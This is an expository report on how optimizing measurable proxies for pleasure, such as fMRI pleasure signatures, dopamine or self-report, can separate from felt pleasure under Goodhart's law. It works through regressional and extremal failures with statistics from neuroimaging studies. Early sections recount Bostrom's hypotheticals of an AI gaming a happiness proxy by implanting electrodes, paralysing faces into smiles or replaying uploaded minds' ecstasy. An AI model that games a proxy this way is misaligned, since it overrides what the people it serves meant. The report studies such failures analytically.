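# How a maximized proxy for pleasure can separate from felt pleasure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart failures

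## Pleasure, its proxies and the four ways a proxy can fail

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Acting on it at scale would require knowing how much pleasure a given brain or computer contains, but no instrument measures pleasure directly. Instruments measure quantities such as blood flow, the concentration of a chemical, or the number a person circles on a questionnaire. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of their real goal. Proxies tend to stop tracking their goals once somebody tries to push them up, a tendency economists call Goodhart's law. An optimizer could therefore drive a reading far above its ordinary level while the pleasure behind it stayed the same or disappeared.

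In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it, ultimately in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers rather than in other human words. Suppose the programmer gives up on a definition and supplies a measurement instead. A sensor records signals from a part of the brain that is active when people enjoy themselves, a program adds up the readings, and the AI's task is to maximize the total.

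In one of Bostrom's examples of what might happen, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only in the ordinary way, with helpful answers, a pleasant manner and money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve this more fully and reliably. Electrodes are rather inefficient, so Bostrom then describes a better method, in which the AI uploads human minds to a computer, gives them the digital equivalent of a drug, records one minute of ecstasy and replays it over and over on fast hardware.

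These stories mix two complaints. One is that the pleasure is real but the world has lost everything else. Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this complaint with a small example. The value of a world is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. Neither can be below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that can measure only happiness moves all the resources there, which really does raise happiness, to 4.25, but leaves no beauty. The total value falls if the world began with 3 of each, and rises slightly if it began with 2 of each.

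The other complaint is that the proxy measure rises but happiness does not. In Bostrom's simplest case, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent smiles. The electrodes may belong here too. Bostrom assumes they would delight the sponsor, but the phrase "pleasure centres" goes back to James Olds's experiments in the 1950s, in which rats stimulated their own brains and appeared to enjoy it. The Next Web (2021) recounts that later neuroscientists doubted this interpretation. The current may have produced only a motivational pull, which they call 'wanting', without any enjoyment.

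An obvious reply to Bostrom is that a really intelligent machine would understand what its programmers meant. Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think the stories assume one particular style of AI, which developers don't have to build. The reply has some force against the first complaint but much less against the second, because a machine that understood that people wanted felt pleasure, and wanted to give it to them, would still have to find out which physical states contain it.

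Whether a proxy tracks felt pleasure matters more in larger projects, and the largest in this literature is *hedonium*, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from given resources. Carl Shulman (2012) introduced the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* for computing hardware that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy. ("Utilitronium" is sometimes a synonym, but according to EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry it can also refer to whatever a utilitarian takes to be ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences.) Shulman argues for taking hedonium seriously because the Sun puts out many times more energy than all life on Earth uses. If a civilization that had colonized the galaxy spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium, the pleasures of humans and animals would be a tiny part of the total. One could then estimate the pleasure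 in the galaxy by multiplying the expected amount of hedonium by the pleasure it yields per joule. If the second figure actually measures a proxy's yield per joule, the error affects the whole estimate.

Bostrom describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might manufacture pleasure. To save resources, it would leave out every mental faculty that its definition of pleasure does not require. It might simulate reward circuitry alone, without memory, perception or language. It might also model neurons coarsely, replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of their machinery. These savings let the AI produce more pleasure if its definition is right. But if the definition is slightly wrong, the AI may remove whatever made the process feel like anything, and fill the universe with computations that nobody experiences.

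### What an optimizer could measure

The goal in all these cases is *felt pleasure*, meaning how good an experience feels to the one who has it. *Valence* is broader and means the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, so it also covers pain. Maximizing felt pleasure assumes that it comes in amounts, which philosophers dispute. The pleasures of a hot bath and a good argument do not obviously share a common ingredient. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen concedes that there are intuitions on both sides and defends dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are two sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, as hot and cold are of temperature. A single number can represent how good an experience feels only if something like this is true.

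Other writers define the number by choice. *Hedonium is AI alignment*, an essay arguing that AI should aim for hedonium, defines the valence of a moment as its preferability. A person ranks the moments of their life by which they would rather live again, and each moment is numbered according to its rank. This is easier to apply than a definition based on feeling, but the person has to rely on memory and may prefer one moment to another for reasons that have little to do with how it felt. The ranking is therefore better treated as evidence about felt pleasure than as felt pleasure itself.

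An optimizer needs something it can read off a brain, a body or a computation. The main candidates are these:

- **fMRI pattern:** a *pleasure signature*, a weighted pattern of activity in a brain scan which researchers train to tell pleasant states from others.
- **Dopamine release:** the amount of this signalling chemical that neurons discharge in the brain's reward circuits.
- **Opioid activity in hedonic hotspots:** chemical signalling at small brain sites where the right stimulation increases 'liking', that is, measurable hedonic reactions, which need not be conscious.
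- **Reward prediction error:** the reward received minus the reward expected, a quantity that a learning program can compute as well as a brain.
- **Symmetry:** the degree of symmetry in the mathematical representation of an experience, which the symmetry theory of valence equates with its pleasantness.
- **Self-report:** the number a person gives when someone asks how good they feel.

Most of these are what Neth calls correlated proxies, where the goal is one feature of the world and the optimizer measures a different one believed to go with it. In the happiness-and-beauty example, the proxy was instead part of the goal. Symmetry is an unusual case because its proponents hold that it is pleasure, not just something that accompanies it. Using dopamine or opioids as a proxy requires neurons, or at least a decision about what would count as dopamine in a machine. Prediction error and symmetry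 are abstract enough to apply to computing hardware, so they are the natural choices for someone who wants to build hedonium, but experience with brains can't confirm that they are good proxies there.

### Goodhart's law and the notation

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people now know a looser version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The idea is probably older than Goodhart's paper. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

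These formulations don't specify how proxies break. Scott Garrabrant (2017), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the law covers at least four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. David Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) treated the four more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and divided some of them further. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed, since neither had formalized the idea. This report uses *Goodhart failure* in their sense.

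The formal version starts from a set of possible states of some system. Each state *s* has a goal value G(*s*), which the optimizer cares about and cannot see, and a proxy value M(*s*), which it can. For present purposes a state is a state of a brain or a computer, G is felt pleasure and M is the reading. The difference between them is the *discrepancy*, ξ (the Greek letter xi), so that

M = G + ξ.

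The equation assumes little beyond a shared scale for the reading M and the pleasure G, because ξ is just M minus G. The important assumptions are about how ξ behaves when somebody starts to optimize M. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, ξ is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, but it could also grow at high readings, change when someone tampers with the brain, or come under the control of another agent.

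Four invented brain recordings show what the optimizer is up against.

| Recording | Felt pleasure (G) | Discrepancy (ξ) | Reading (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 4 | +3 | 7 |
| D | 2 | +1 | 3 |

The optimizer has access only to the last column. It can pick the state with the highest reading, which is C. This is *selection*, which means choosing among the states without changing them. Here it yields a pleasure of 4, although C's reading is 7, and it passes over A, the best of the four. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a threshold *c*, where the optimizer keeps only the states with M of at least *c*. Raising the threshold, or picking the highest scorer from a larger pool, increases *optimization strength*, meaning that the proxy ends up further from its ordinary values.

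The optimizer can also run a current through the brain recorded in D until the reading climbs from 3 to 9. This is *intervention*, which means changing a state so that its proxy value rises. The equation does not determine how the six extra points divide between G and ξ. Most of them may be pleasure if the current acts on whatever makes the experience pleasant, but they are all discrepancy if it acts only on the tissue under the sensor. Even a perfect record of how pleasure and readings went together in undisturbed brains would not be enough to tell which had happened.

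### The four mechanisms

Garrabrant illustrates all four with basketball, where height is a proxy for ability.

Recording C was a case of regressional failure. Selecting for a high proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for the difference between the proxy and the goal, so the selected option tends to achieve less of the goal than its proxy value suggests. Tall people play basketball better on average, but the best player, according to Garrabrant, was only 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well.

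In extremal failure, states with very high proxy readings differ in kind from the ordinary states in which people observed the link between proxy and goal, and the link no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, walked with leg braces and would have struggled to play basketball at all.

Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, but causal failure requires an intervention. Someone raises the proxy in a way that leaves the goal unchanged. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. A simple test for this mechanism is to stop intervening and look for cases where the proxy is already high. Good basketball players found this way really are tall.

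In adversarial failure, an optimizer's reliance on a proxy gives other agents a reason to make high proxy readings coincide with their own goals, which may differ from the optimizer's. For example, aspiring players who know that professional teams look for height may lie about how tall they are.

The four failures are not always sharply distinct, and Manheim and Garrabrant say they often occur together. Adversarial failure works through the other three, when another agent deliberately worsens the noise, steers the optimizer into an extreme region or tampers with causes. Garrabrant thinks this is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which fits a setting of banks and governments. Causal failure matters more when the goal is pleasure. Garrabrant could hardly find a serious example of it, and remarked that most candidates, such as eating caviar to become rich, sound silly because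 people seldom make the mistake. An electrode that raises activity in a reward circuit is a more plausible example, and competent scientists could be wrong about it for years.

### Checking the result

In the usual examples of Goodhart's law, the goal is hard to measure in advance or expensive to measure often, but people can eventually compare it with the proxy. A team that drafts a player for height soon finds out whether the player can play, and a firm that rewards its staff for sales calls can check its profits at the end of the year. Felt pleasure is different because only the one who feels it can observe it directly. Everyone else has to infer it from reports and behaviour, which are also proxies. Olds's rats show how behaviour can mislead. An animal that stimulates itself to exhaustion looks blissful, and this was the evidence for calling the stimulated sites pleasure centres.

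Shulman's essay acknowledges that any measurement of pleasure and pain depends on premises about definitions and values. It proposes using data such as agents' judgments and choices and the number of neuron-equivalents involved. These data are sensible, but choices can follow 'wanting' rather than pleasure, and a neuron count measures a system's size, not whether it feels pleasure.

*Illusionists should try to build hedonium* argues that pain and pleasure are physical processes, not something that such processes cause or accompany. On this view, pleasure is not a hidden quantity, and an investigator can hope to observe it eventually, but only after working out which process it is.

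When nobody can observe the goal, Garrabrant suggests optimizing one proxy and using a second, with independent errors, to estimate how well things really went. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they hold back some of their data for testing. An experimenter might search for brain states that score highly on a pleasure signature and then ask the people in the scanner how they feel. But if researchers trained the signature on states that people had called pleasant, any systematic error in how people report pleasure is also built into the signature. The errors are then not independent, and the two measures will agree in the cases where both are wrong.

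The second proxy is at least available for living people, who can report what they feel. The stripped-down minds in Bostrom's account of hedonium have no language for such reports and no memory of the previous moment, because the optimizer removed both to save energy. We could consult only the criterion the optimizer used to build them.

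## Regressional failure: selecting for the error in a brain measure of pleasure

In regressional failure, the state with the highest reading contains less pleasure than the reading indicates. The size of the gap depends on how much of the reading is error. Pleasure signatures are a good example because researchers have published figures on how well one of them performs.

### The pleasure signature

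Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023), in *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain*, pooled fMRI scans of 494 people from 28 earlier studies. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for the activity of neurons. Ten of the studies, with 224 people, involved something pleasant: music, pictures of appetizing food, erotic images, cues that promised money, or social scenes such as videos of a mother's own infant. The other 18, with 270 people, involved pain, unpleasant emotions or demanding mental tasks. The team used a regression algorithm to find weights, one for each of 35,291 small volumes of brain, that would distinguish the pleasant group from the rest whatever the source of the pleasure. They limited the search to regions that contain hedonic hotspots, regions connected to them, and others involved in motivation and emotion.

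To score a new scan, the team computes the cosine similarity between the scan and the weights. The score is 1 if the two patterns are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It measures resemblance, not strength, so doubling every value in a scan leaves the score unchanged.

The training data also didn't include how much pleasure each person felt. The labels recorded only which study, and which kind of study, each scan came from. In eight of the ten pleasure studies, participants' ratings had confirmed that the material was pleasant or appetizing. The other two used monetary cues, which the team included because such cues usually make people feel good. The resulting classifier separates pleasant conditions from others, but using it as a target for optimization also requires that higher scores mean more pleasure.

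The team tested the signature on four further data sets. In the first, people drank beverages that ranged from neutral to mildly pleasant. In the second, they chose winning captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, or did a matching task with descriptive captions and no humour. The last two involved money, which changed the value of the reward but had little effect on pleasure, so the team expected weaker results.

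| Test | People | Mean score in each condition | AUROC | Effect size (d) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant v. neutral drink | 13 | 0.033 v. −0.003 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.058 |
| Humorous v. descriptive captions | 24 | 0.137 v. 0.118 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.004 |
| Cue for $5 v. cue for $1 | 26 | 0.043 v. 0.022 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.083 |
| Monetary gain v. loss | 26 | 0.044 v. 0.029 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

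AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two conditions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The effect size d is a difference measured in units of standard deviation.

As predicted, the signature responded more to differences in pleasure than to differences in money across the four tests together (P = 0.02). Kragel's team also tested a rival pattern from *A multivariate brain signature for reward* (2023), which separated gains from losses well (AUROC = 0.85) but could not pick out the pleasant states. The pleasure signature therefore detects more than reward. However, the samples are small. Only the humour test was significant on its own (P < 0.05), and the 95% confidence interval for taste runs from 0.62 to 0.97, which includes the signature's result for money, 0.68.

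The mean scores give an optimizer less reason for confidence than the AUROCs do. Captioning cartoons without any jokes scored much higher (0.118) than a pleasant drink (0.033), and the prospect of $5 scored slightly higher than the drink. The comparison is a little unfair, since the scans come from different experiments and the captioning may have been agreeable. But an optimizer that searches a large and varied pool has to make comparisons like this. The standard errors in the humour test also imply that scores varied across people by about 0.06, three times the average difference between the two tasks, so picking the highest score in that data set would mostly mean picking a person whose brain scores high on everything.

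The most direct evidence that the signature's score tracks felt pleasure comes from an experiment with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Kragel and colleagues reanalysed data from 19 people who saw erotic images and played for money, once on naloxone and once on a saline placebo. On naloxone they rated the erotic images less pleasant (d = −0.48), and the signature's score fell by a similar amount (d = −0.49). Neither measure fell significantly for money. Both drops only just reached significance, and they are group averages, so the people whose scores fell most may not be the ones whose pleasure fell most. The signature's weights also tend to be higher where the gene for the mu-opioid receptor is more active, but the simple correlation is only 0.07.

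### Evidence since 2023

No larger study seems to have repeated these tests, but *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses* (Luo, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2024) used the signature in an experiment on hot sauce. Participants tasted strong sauce, mild sauce and water, first without warning and then after coloured cues that indicated the strength. Among those who liked spicy food, the cues changed the response in the signature's areas (P = 0.042) but did not significantly change how much people said they liked the taste (P = 0.10). Both results are close to the significance threshold and could easily reflect the same underlying effect, so this is only a hint that the brain measure can change when pleasure does not.

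Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, built a new decoder to predict how pleasant or unpleasant an experience felt. They pumped chocolate or capsaicin (the compound that makes chillies burn) into the mouths of 58 people, who continuously rated the experience. The decoder's predictions correlated with these ratings at an average of 0.11, and at 0.10 in a separate sample of 62 people. A second decoder, which predicted how intense the feeling was whether it was good or bad, did better, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.16. Ke, Song and colleagues (2025), who decoded emotion from patterns of brain connectivity in people watching films, likewise identified a signature of arousal that different people and films shared. If brain scans carry more information about how strongly people feel than about whether they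 feel good, then arousal is probably part of the error in a pleasure score, and selection would favour exciting states as well as pleasant ones.

The error probably also depends on the kind of pleasure. According to the preprint *Neural representations and functional connections underlie distinct and shared positive affect*, the brain patterns that predict good feelings from money, social media, music and happy memories are partly shared and partly specific to each type. A general signature uses the shared part, so it may underrate pleasures that rely on the type-specific part.

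### How much pleasure selection delivers

The loss from selecting for error is easiest to calculate when pleasure and error both have normal (bell-curve) distributions. In the equation M = G + ξ, suppose that the pleasure G and the error ξ are independent and both average zero, so that a positive value means more pleasure or error than in the average state.

Since the error has nothing to do with the pleasure, the covariance of G and M is simply Var(G), the variance of pleasure. The variance of the readings is Var(G) + Var(ξ). For normal variables, the expected value of G at a given reading *m* is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the readings:

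E[G | M = *m*] = *m* × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in readings that comes from pleasure. It equals ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and pleasure. The formula is simpler in standard deviations. A state that is *z* standard deviations above average on the proxy is, on average, ρ*z* standard deviations above average in pleasure. The number of candidates matters only because the winner of a larger pool has a higher *z*.

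Now assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5; nobody has measured the correlation between a brain signature and felt pleasure. Among 1,000 states, the highest reading will be about 3.24 standard deviations above average, and the expected pleasure of that state is 1.62 standard deviations above average. Among a million states, the figures are about 4.86 and 2.43. Expected pleasure rises by half, but so does the gap between the reading and expected pleasure, from 1.62 to 2.43.

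The gap looks even larger on the common scale of the equation M = G + ξ. A correlation of 0.5 means that the variance of the error is three times that of pleasure, so the standard deviation of the readings is twice that of pleasure. The highest of 1,000 readings is therefore 6.48 standard deviations of pleasure above the mean, of which 1.62 are pleasure and 4.86 are error.

Selection still helps in this example. The best-scoring of the 1,000 states has only about a one in thirty chance of being less pleasant than average, and without other information the optimizer can't do better than to pick it. Its only error is in its estimate of how much pleasure it will get. Someone who could observe pleasure directly would find a state at 3.24, which is twice as high.

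If the correlation were 0.1, close to what Lee and colleagues found between their decoder and people's ratings, the highest-scoring of 1,000 would have an expected pleasure 0.32 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest-scoring of a million 0.49. The correlation with felt pleasure may be higher than 0.1, because ratings contain errors and Lee's team was predicting moment-to-moment changes instead of comparing very different experiences.

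### When large errors are common

Normal distributions have light tails, so values far from the average are extremely rare. Extreme errors in brain scans may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. In the naloxone analysis, Kragel and colleagues discarded three brain maps for erotic images and two for money as extreme outliers, from a group of about 20 people. Luo and colleagues excluded four participants who had moved their heads too much and two with poor images. Researchers remove such scans before analysis, but a program that ranks everything by score will keep any faulty scan that scores high.

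Even a few of these can ruin a large search. Suppose, again for illustration, that one scan in 1,000 has a fault that gives it a higher score than any fault-free scan, whatever the person feels. Among the other scans, the correlation is still 0.5.

| Candidates | Expected pleasure, normal errors only | Expected pleasure, one faulty scan in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
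| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 0.00 |

A pool of 100 probably contains no faulty scans, so selection works almost as well as it did when no scans were faulty. A pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. In a pool of a million, the winning state is certain to have a faulty scan, and on average it is no more pleasant than a state picked at random.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove results of this kind for smooth distributions. They keep the equation M = G + ξ, assume that goal and error are independent, and ask how strongly the proxy and the goal correlate among the top scorers. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly as selection tightens. If the goal is evenly spread between two limits and the error has an exponential distribution,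 the correlation reaches exactly zero at a threshold, and selecting beyond it does not increase the goal.

When errors follow a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a roughly constant factor, so huge errors remain possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal is also bounded, the correlation between the goal and the measure becomes negative among the top scorers. To pass a high threshold, a state with little pleasure needs a larger error than a state with a lot. Power-law errors that exceed a given size tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that size, so the less pleasant states tend to overshoot the threshold further and get the highest readings. As selection gets stricter, the expected pleasure of the selected states first rises and then falls back to the average of the whole pool, much as in the example with faulty scans.

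From this case they derive a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49% of candidates, and if the correlation is 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide assumes small errors and a bounded goal, and it is too strict when the errors have lighter tails. But no brain measure of pleasure comes near these correlations.

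El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect *weak* when the correlation among top scorers is near zero, so that more optimization is useless, and *strong* when the correlation is negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) instead defines the terms by what happens to the expected value of the goal. In the *benign* case, the correlation disappears but the expected value still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, it stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The same situation can therefore be strong by the older definition and weak by the newer one.

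| Pleasure | Error | Expected pleasure as selection gets stricter | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded | Exponential | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, larger where pleasure is low | Falls to the minimum | Not covered | Strong |

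The last row comes from Majka and El-Mhamdi, who drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. This changes little for normal distributions. If *c* is the covariance between goal and error, the slope in the earlier formula becomes (Var(G) + *c*) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2*c*), and the expected goal still rises with the proxy as long as the two are positively correlated. Dependence matters much more when the tails are heavy. In their example, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest, so a search for high readings finds states with a huge error and almost none of the goal. Oddly, the goal then falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because of how the example links the two.

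A brain measure of pleasure could have a dependence like this. If arousal inflates the score, the most inflated readings might come from intense states that are not pleasant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme version. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Selecting for higher scores then lowers the expected goal without limit, and checking only the average size of the errors would not reveal this.

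These theorems describe the limit as scores grow without bound, which the pleasure signature can't reach because its score is a cosine and never exceeds 1. Its errors therefore don't strictly follow a power law. But the example with faulty scans requires only errors that score higher than real pleasure. Real pleasure scored below 0.14 on average in the validation tests, so errors could score much higher.

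### If pleasure itself has a heavy tail

In the cases so far, pleasure has had a light tail or an upper limit. The conclusion changes if some pleasures are vastly more intense than others, because a very high reading may then come from a very intense pleasure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection gets stricter.

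Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, argue that human pleasure and pain do vary this much. They propose that the most intense experiences are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that people can reach them often enough for this to matter in practice. In a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, they asked people to recall the two most pleasurable experiences of their lives and say how many times better the best was than the second best. They received 97 usable responses and kept 77 for the main analysis of pleasure. The median answer was 2, and a quarter answered 3.5 or more. If each step down from the top halved the intensity, the greatest pleasure would be about 100 times as intense as one six or seven steps below it.

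They also simulated people who drew 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences from either a normal or a lognormal distribution. A lognormal variable has a normally distributed logarithm, which gives it a long upper tail. The lognormal version matched the survey better at all three sample sizes.

The survey is weak evidence for a claim this large. It relies on people's memory and their ability to compare feelings as ratios, and 13 of the 77 had rated their second most pleasurable experience above their first on a scale from 0 to 10. Some people may also exaggerate. The gaps further down could be much smaller than the gap between a person's best and second-best experiences. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge most of these problems and call for a larger survey. They also cite other evidence, such as the entomologist Justin Schmidt's index of insect stings, where each level is supposed to hurt about ten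 times as much as the one below. One reason to doubt the claim is that intense feelings presumably use energy, so evolution should have made them only as strong as necessary to drive behaviour. They reply that many sources of pleasure or pain occasionally coincide, and the brain needs spare capacity for those occasions.

If they are right, selection would stay useful for longer, but how much longer depends on how the errors are distributed. A lognormal tail is heavier than a normal one and lighter than any power law. With normal errors, the highest readings would come mostly from intense pleasures. With power-law errors, or faulty scans that score higher than everything else, the highest readings in a large enough pool would still come mostly from error.

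The proxy also has to register intensity, or an optimizer can't use it to find the most intense pleasures. A score based on cosine similarity does not, since a response with the same shape and 100 times the strength gets the same score. Self-reports have a similar weakness. In the survey, 88% of people described a larger ratio between their two greatest pleasures than their own scores from 0 to 10 implied, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people squeeze a wide range of intensities into the top of the scale.

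### Reducing the shortfall

The most effective remedy is a better proxy. In the Gaussian example, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.75 would give the best of 1,000 states an expected pleasure of 2.43, the same as the best of a million states at the original correlation. One way to do this is to scan each state four times and average the readings, which cuts the variance of independent errors to a quarter, so 4,000 scans can achieve about the same result as a million. This works only for errors that change from one scan to the next. If a state scores high because it is exciting, it will score high every time, and the researcher needs measures with different weaknesses. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for the same goal, though they leave the method to future work.

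A second remedy is to shrink the estimate by multiplying each reading by the slope from the formula. With a correlation of 0.5, the slope is 0.25, so a reading of 6.48 becomes an estimate of 1.62. If all the readings are equally reliable, this corrects the estimates without changing which option the optimizer chooses. If they are not, it can change the choice. A reading of 6 from an instrument with a slope of 0.25 gives an estimate of 1.5, while a reading of 3 from one with a slope of 0.75 gives 2.25, so the option with the lower reading has the higher expected pleasure. When large errors are common, the correction should be stronger for higher readings, and it is better to discard a reading far beyond anything that sound scans produce. Shrinking the estimate requires knowing how much of the variation is error, which nobody can find out from the readings alone.

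Garrabrant's second proxy with independent errors helps here. Suppose a researcher picks the best of 1,000 states by one measure and then takes a reading with another of the same quality. The first reading will be about 6.48 in units of pleasure. The second wasn't used to choose the state, so its error averages zero, and the reading's expected value is 1.62, the true expected pleasure. A single second reading is too noisy to be much use, but the average of the second readings over 100 such winners would be accurate to within about 0.2.

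If the errors of the two measures instead have a correlation of 0.5, half of the first measure's error of 4.86 will also appear in the second. The second reading will then average 4.05, and the researcher will believe that the winners are two and a half times as pleasant as they are. Two fMRI scores from the same scan would share its faults, while a chemical measure would at least involve a different instrument. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* combined fMRI with positron emission tomography, which can show how many opioid receptors are available for a tracer to bind to. The study still relied on listeners' ratings to identify the pleasurable moments in the fMRI data, so even these two methods are not fully independent.

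The second measure must also play no part in the selection. A researcher who discards every winner that fails this check and keeps searching until one passes has selected on both measures. The final state will probably be better than one chosen by the first measure alone, but both of its readings will be too high, and the researcher will need a third measure to find out by how much.

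## Extremal failure: pushing a proxy beyond the range where it was tested

A researcher can correct for noise in a measure of pleasure by averaging several readings or shrinking the estimate. Both corrections assume that readings are related to pleasure in the same way at high readings as at ordinary ones, which is false in extremal failure. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of sugar. Humans evolved to like sugar because it went with nutrition and survival in their ancestors' environment. Modern people can get far more sugar than their ancestors could, and in those amounts it makes them less healthy.

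### Two ways the relation can break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal failure. In the first, *model insufficiency*, the proxy is a simplified version of the goal that works well enough among ordinary states. They write it as

M = G(*s*) + G′(*s*),

where G′ is the error that the simplification introduces in state *s*. It plays the part of the discrepancy ξ, but it is not random noise. It depends on the state, and it can be tiny where researchers collected their data and enormous elsewhere. This often happens when someone fits a straight line to a relation that is really curved.

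Suppose that a stimulus of strength *s* produces a pleasure of *s* − *s*³/100, and that researchers have tested only strengths up to 2. The proxy M = *s* fits their data almost perfectly. At a strength of 2, it predicts a pleasure of 2, and the true figure is 1.92. But pleasure peaks at a strength of about 5.8 and falls to zero at 10, where the proxy predicts a pleasure of 10.

The second form is a *change of regime*. Here the proxy may be exactly right in the range where people tested it, but a different rule applies beyond some reading *a*:

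G = M + *x* if M ≤ *a*,

G = M + *y* if M > *a*.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so the relation between measured wind and damage changes at that point. The physical relation itself can also change, since wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. A measure of pleasure could fail in either way. A scanner might distort very strong signals, or a strongly stimulated brain might go into a seizure.

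More careful work within the tested range can help with an oversimplified model, because the curve the model misses is already faintly present there, but it can't reveal a change of regime that begins outside the range.

Garrabrant also describes a case in which the proxy and the goal are correlated normal variables, but only points within a certain distance of the average are possible. The table gives results for a correlation of 0.5 and a limit of 5 standard deviations.

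| Reading (standard deviations above average) | Expected pleasure without the limit | Expected pleasure with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.51 |
| 4.9 | 2.45 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

The possible states form a disc, and the one with the highest reading is at its edge, where pleasure is exactly average. In a brain, a limit like this could come from a fixed supply of energy or neurons, so that the last increase in the reading uses up what pleasure needed. The limit rules out only about one state in 18,000, so it would hardly change the correlation between reading and pleasure in any realistic data set. Selecting the state with the highest reading works well until the pool contains roughly 40,000 states, when the selected state typically has a reading of about 4. In a pool of about 200 million, the selected state has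 a reading near 4.9 and much less pleasure.

Extremal failure differs from regressional failure in that a higher reading may not bring more pleasure, even on average. In the regressional case, with normally distributed variables and no limit, picking a higher reading always gives more pleasure on average, though less than the reading suggests. For extremal failure, Garrabrant advises choosing a state with a high reading, but not so high that it belongs to a drastically different domain from the one where people learned the proxy.

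### A scan that copies the weight map

The pleasure signature's score is a cosine, so its maximum is 1, reached only when a scan is proportional to the weights. The averages that Kragel and colleagues reported for a pleasant drink (0.033) and humorous captions (0.137) correspond to angles of about 88 and 82 degrees between scan and weights; 90 degrees would mean no resemblance. At a score of 0.137, less than 2% of the scan's squared signal lies in the direction of the weights, compared with all of it at a score of 1.

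Such a scan may include activity that has nothing to do with pleasure. A decoder's weights are set to tell states apart and may not resemble any of those states, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explained in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A decoder may give a large weight to a place unrelated to its target because activity there helps to cancel noise.

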